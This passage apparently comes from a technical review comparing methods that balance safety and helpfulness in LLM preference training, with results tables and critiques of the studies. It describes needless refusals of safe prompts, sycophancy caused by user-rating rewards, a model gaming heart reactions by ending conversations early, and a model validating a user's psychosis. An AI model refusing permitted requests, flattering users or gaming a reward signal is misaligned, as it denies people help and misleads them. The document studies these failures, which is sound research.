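| DPO, dropping pairs with an unsafe preferred answer | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused 31 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31 harmful answers and refused 8 safe prompts. Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's extra refusals to its strict constraint. The training data may matter as much, because editing labels can't teach a model to answer the video-game question unless the dataset includes good answers to similar questions.

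Kim and colleagues' other tests show how easily a judge can mix up helpfulness and safety. When GPT-4 graded helpfulness on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, SafeDPO came first, but human annotators gave it 0.499 for helpfulness and the model it started from 0.868. For safety, they gave SafeDPO 0.943 and the starting model 0.43. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 gave safer answers extra credit for helpfulness. A developer who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that SafeDPO made the model safer without making it less helpful.

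### Bi-factorial preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues also put safety marks into the preference data, but they give each pair a numerical target instead of a winner. The target is

g = 1.5 × (1 if the more helpful answer is safe) − 0.5 × (1 if the less helpful answer is safe) − α

where each bracket is 0 if the answer is unsafe. The table gives the targets for an α of 0.5, the value in their small worked example.

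| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 |

When both answers are unsafe, the method's target is negative, which trains the policy to prefer the less helpful answer. Under SafeDPO, such a pair has no effect on training.

The loss is the squared difference between g/τ and the policy's log odds for the more helpful answer, measured relative to the reference model. τ plays the role of β. With τ = 1 and g = −1, the policy that minimizes the loss cuts the odds of the dangerous answer to 37% of their value under the reference model. With τ = 0.01, as in the main experiments, those odds fall almost to zero.

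The paper gives α as −0.5 for those experiments. With that value, the printed formula would train the policy to rank a dangerous answer equal to a safe but less helpful one, and to rank the more useful of two dangerous answers higher. This contradicts the ranking Zhang and colleagues intended, so one of the signs is probably a misprint.

Mistral 7B was trained on 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared with models trained in other ways. The safety column gives the share of harmless answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content.

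| Method and data | Helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Harmless answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91% |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.71% |
| IPO, both | 13.15 | 89.76% |
| Reinforcement learning with ArmoRM's scores | 10.83 | 64.88% |
| Bi-factorial | 13.33 | 95.24% |

The gap between DPO and the bi-factorial method on the mixed data is large, but most of it may not come from the safety labels. IPO uses a squared loss with the same positive target for every pair, and it reaches 89.76% without treating conflicts differently. The bi-factorial method also draws equal batches from the two datasets. Without that balancing, and with α at 0, its rate falls to 89%, about the same as IPO's.

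ArmoRM's poor result is a reason to be cautious about using a general reward model for safety training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ArmoRM's scores for good and bad answers were too close together for the policy to learn much. ArmoRM may have been a poor match for this policy, so the result doesn't show that separate scores fail in general.

Despite the warning from UltraFeedback's creators, Zhang and colleagues marked all of its answers as safe, on the grounds that people had filtered the data. If UltraFeedback contains dangerous answers with high ratings, the bi-factorial method will treat them as safe and reward them. The method's main tests also don't measure needless refusals, so the comparison with SafeDPO is incomplete.

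### Whether conflicting labels make a policy less safe

The XSTest results come closest to a controlled experiment on this question, because Kim and colleagues trained their DPO models from the same starting model and dataset and varied mainly the labels. With helpfulness labels, the model answered 29 of the 200 unsafe prompts harmlessly. Dropping the pairs with an unsafe preferred answer raised this to 53, and SafeDPO's edited labels raised it to 200. Dropping such a pair stops the model from being trained toward the unsafe answer, while reversing its label also trains the model toward the safe one. SafeDPO can also add a margin, but its safety was already high without one.

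This is strong evidence that label conflicts can affect the policy, at least when the data has many risky prompts. It doesn't show how much harm they do in a general dataset like UltraFeedback, where conflicts are probably rarer. The labels also recorded only helpfulness, whereas a collapsed label usually gives safety some indirect influence.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that helpfulness training reduced safety. Its Llama-3 model initially gave harmless answers to 46.7% of harmful requests. DPO on helpfulness data lowered this to 30.0%, while DPO on safety data raised it to 90.4%. The helpfulness win rate, initially 50.0%, rose to 68.3% after helpfulness training and fell to 35.9% after safety training. A safer starting model may lose less safety, since Tülu 2's safety score stayed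 at about 92 after training on UltraFeedback.

### The safety-helpfulness ceiling

Huang and colleagues argue that the trade-off comes from the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt, then paired the highest-scoring safe answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring unsafe answer, as the rejected one. If all the answers were safe, they used the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. After training on safety and helpfulness prompts together, the model gave harmless answers more than 99% of the time, but its helpfulness win rate stayed between 53% and 54.4% however many answers they sampled. On the safety prompts, over 30% of the sampled answers received the lowest helpfulness grade.

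MORA is based on the view that a prompt asking only for something dangerous leaves no room for an answer that is both safe and very helpful. The method uses a language model to merge such a prompt with an ordinary request. For example, a merged prompt might ask for a poison and also for advice on storing garden chemicals. The policy can then learn to decline the first part and answer the second well.

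In a test that combined PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, MORA reached 96.5% for harmlessness and 79.1% for helpfulness. Ordinary DPO reached 56.2% and 71.1%, and the best competing method reached 94.0% and 70.1%.

The merged prompts look useful, but the experiment doesn't prove that prompts cause the ceiling. All the sampled answers came from the same model, so that model could be the cause instead. A more skillful model might explain a refusal and offer real help in response to the same prompt. Some of MORA's gain may also come from how it selects pairs. The harmlessness test, AdvBench, contains only harmful requests, so a high score doesn't rule out needless refusals.

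### Olmo 3 through its training stages

Experiments with a few datasets can't show what happens in a complete training process. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) follows Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with public data and checkpoints, from the base model through two stages of supervised training, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning.

The study used 43,960 questions, each posing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury". A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on both values, and a Bradley-Terry model used the results to rank the values. Safety-related values rose during supervised training, which included datasets made for safety, then fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning had little effect, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

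Refusals complicate the result. For many safety-related values, the answer with the highest possible grade was a refusal, so a model could rank higher just by refusing more. The researchers made a second set of questions without refusals, but even there the safety-related values tended to move together. The fall during DPO could therefore mean that Olmo became more dangerous, that it stopped refusing harmless requests, or both. In one clearly bad example, the model learned during DPO to validate a user's psychosis.

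The study also offers some evidence that the preference labels caused the change. The researchers measured how the starting model's internal activations differed between chosen and rejected answers, averaged the difference over the dataset, and compared it with the direction associated with each value. This comparison predicted better than chance which values would rise or fall. In the most influential training pair for the psychosis example, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Other pairs had the opposite preference, and the researchers note that their method can't explain why those had less effect. They also didn't compare Olmo with a version trained on labels that gave safety priority, so the study shows that a preference stage can undo safety gains, but not that collapsed ratings were the reason.

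### Safety that persisted in agents

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found much less erosion of safety when models acted through simulated tools. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 mostly legitimate requests that are easy to carry out dangerously. A user might ask for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without saying how much. The safe response is to check the records or ask the user, and a refusal is seldom necessary.

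Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, some on safety, some on helpfulness, and some on one after the other. Language models graded each attempt from 0 to 3 on both axes. The measure of persistence is

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

In Plaut's experiments, models kept an average of 84% of their safety gain after later helpfulness training, with individual results from 64% to 105%. For example, if safety-only training gives a safety score of 2.5 and helpfulness-only training gives 1.5, a model that scores 2.34 after both has kept 84% of the gain. Later safety training removed nearly all of the helpfulness gain, leaving averages of 11% and 4% at the two settings of β.

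This is consistent with the Olmo result because safety means something different here. A habit of checking before acting may be compatible with being helpful in a way that refusing isn't. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would make any earlier training appear to persist.

Across all the training setups, changes in safety and helpfulness were strongly negatively correlated, with an R² of 0.77. In the training data, the two ratings were almost unrelated, with an R² of 0.01. Plaut also trained models on the average of the two ratings and found that these models fell on the same trend line.

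The averaged labels behind that last result contained no conflicts between safety and helpfulness. Plaut kept a pair only if the averages differed by at least 2 points, so the differences on the two ratings had to add up to at least 4. Neither difference can exceed 3, so the chosen answer was at least 1 point better on both axes. The models still didn't learn to be both safe and helpful, although the data contained examples. A trade-off in a trained policy therefore doesn't prove that its labels conflicted. However, there were far fewer of these pairs than of the others, and more data might have changed the outcome.

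### User reactions as an additional reward

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its offline tests had looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward.

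Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would mark an answer with a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They combined this "Love" reward with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They compared three versions of the model with real users, each on at least a million prompts.

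| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Love weight | Change in heart reactions | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | none | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the aggressive version learned to say goodbye too early. In one case it did so several times to a user typing gibberish. The helpfulness reward fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Safety also worsened by a similar amount in both.

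A developer can weaken a safety reward without changing its weight by adding another reward that favors different responses. With the helpfulness and safety weights unchanged, adding a Love weight of 0.3 reduces safety's share of the total from 30% to 23% and helpfulness's from 70% to 54%. This may also be what happened at OpenAI.

Here the two objectives did conflict. The Love model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to compensate. But as they describe it, the safety model scored only answers to adversarial prompts, while the Love model scored only answers to prompts from ordinary users. If an ordinary user asked for something dangerous, the Love model could penalize the refusal, and the safety model would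 not score it.

Keeping the rewards separate still let Han and colleagues see what got worse with each increase in the Love weight. They suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. That would probably stop the premature goodbyes, but protecting appropriate refusals would need a similar condition on safety, applied to the same prompts.

### Reporting a reward model's safety score separately

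Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark before using it to train a policy, but the average score can hide a weakness in safety. *RewardBench 2* weights its six domains equally, so a 6-point drop in safety lowers the average by only 1 point. In the benchmark's original results, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, has the highest average (77.2) but scores 90.9 on safety, while a Skywork model with an average of 75.3 scores 96.9 on safety. ArmoRM averages 66.5 and scores 82.2 on safety.

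Even the separate safety score doesn't detect over-refusal. Each safety item has four answers, and the correct one always declines the request, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. Developers also need a score on requests that should be answered, such as XSTest's safe prompts.

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good policy. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and results, but the tests covered mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following, not safety. The paper also trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, while some of the highest-scoring ones did worse because they came from a different model lineage than the policy.

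### Why the policy's own answers need testing

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that choosing a different benchmark does not solve this problem. When a developer corrects one bias in a reward model, such as a preference for long answers, the correction may succeed, push the policy toward a different bias, or go too far and make the answers worse. They show that all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed test set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

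A reward model's test-set score isn't enough to predict how often the trained policy will give bad answers, because the test set contains answers already collected, while the policy's answers also depend on the model it started from. Suppose a corrected reward model scores overconfident answers 1 point too high, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The optimal policy's odds of giving such an answer are then exp(2), or about 7.4, times the starting model's odds. If the starting model is overconfident 1% of the time, the trained model will be overconfident about 7% of the time. If the starting model is overconfident 30% of the time, the trained model will be overconfident about 76% of the time. The reward model's test-set score is the same in both cases.

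Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and left scores on a multiple-choice test unchanged. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success.

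They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by scoring answers from the policies trained before and after the correction on true quality and every other bias of concern. In practice nobody can measure true quality perfectly, so the result depends on good judges. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. They recommend testing with at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

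The same reasoning applies to a safety correction, such as reversing labels or raising the weight of a safety head. The developer should collect the policy's answers to dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary requests, both before and after the change. Each answer needs separate scores for safety, helpfulness and needless refusal. The judge should not be the model that supplied the training signal. Plaut used two judges and always tested a policy with the one it hadn't been trained on, which makes it harder for a policy to pass by learning one judge's quirks. People should also score a sample, because GPT-4 and the human annotators disagreed widely about SafeDPO's helpfulness. Even a thorough test covers only the axes the developer lists, and OpenAI's list did not include sycophancy.
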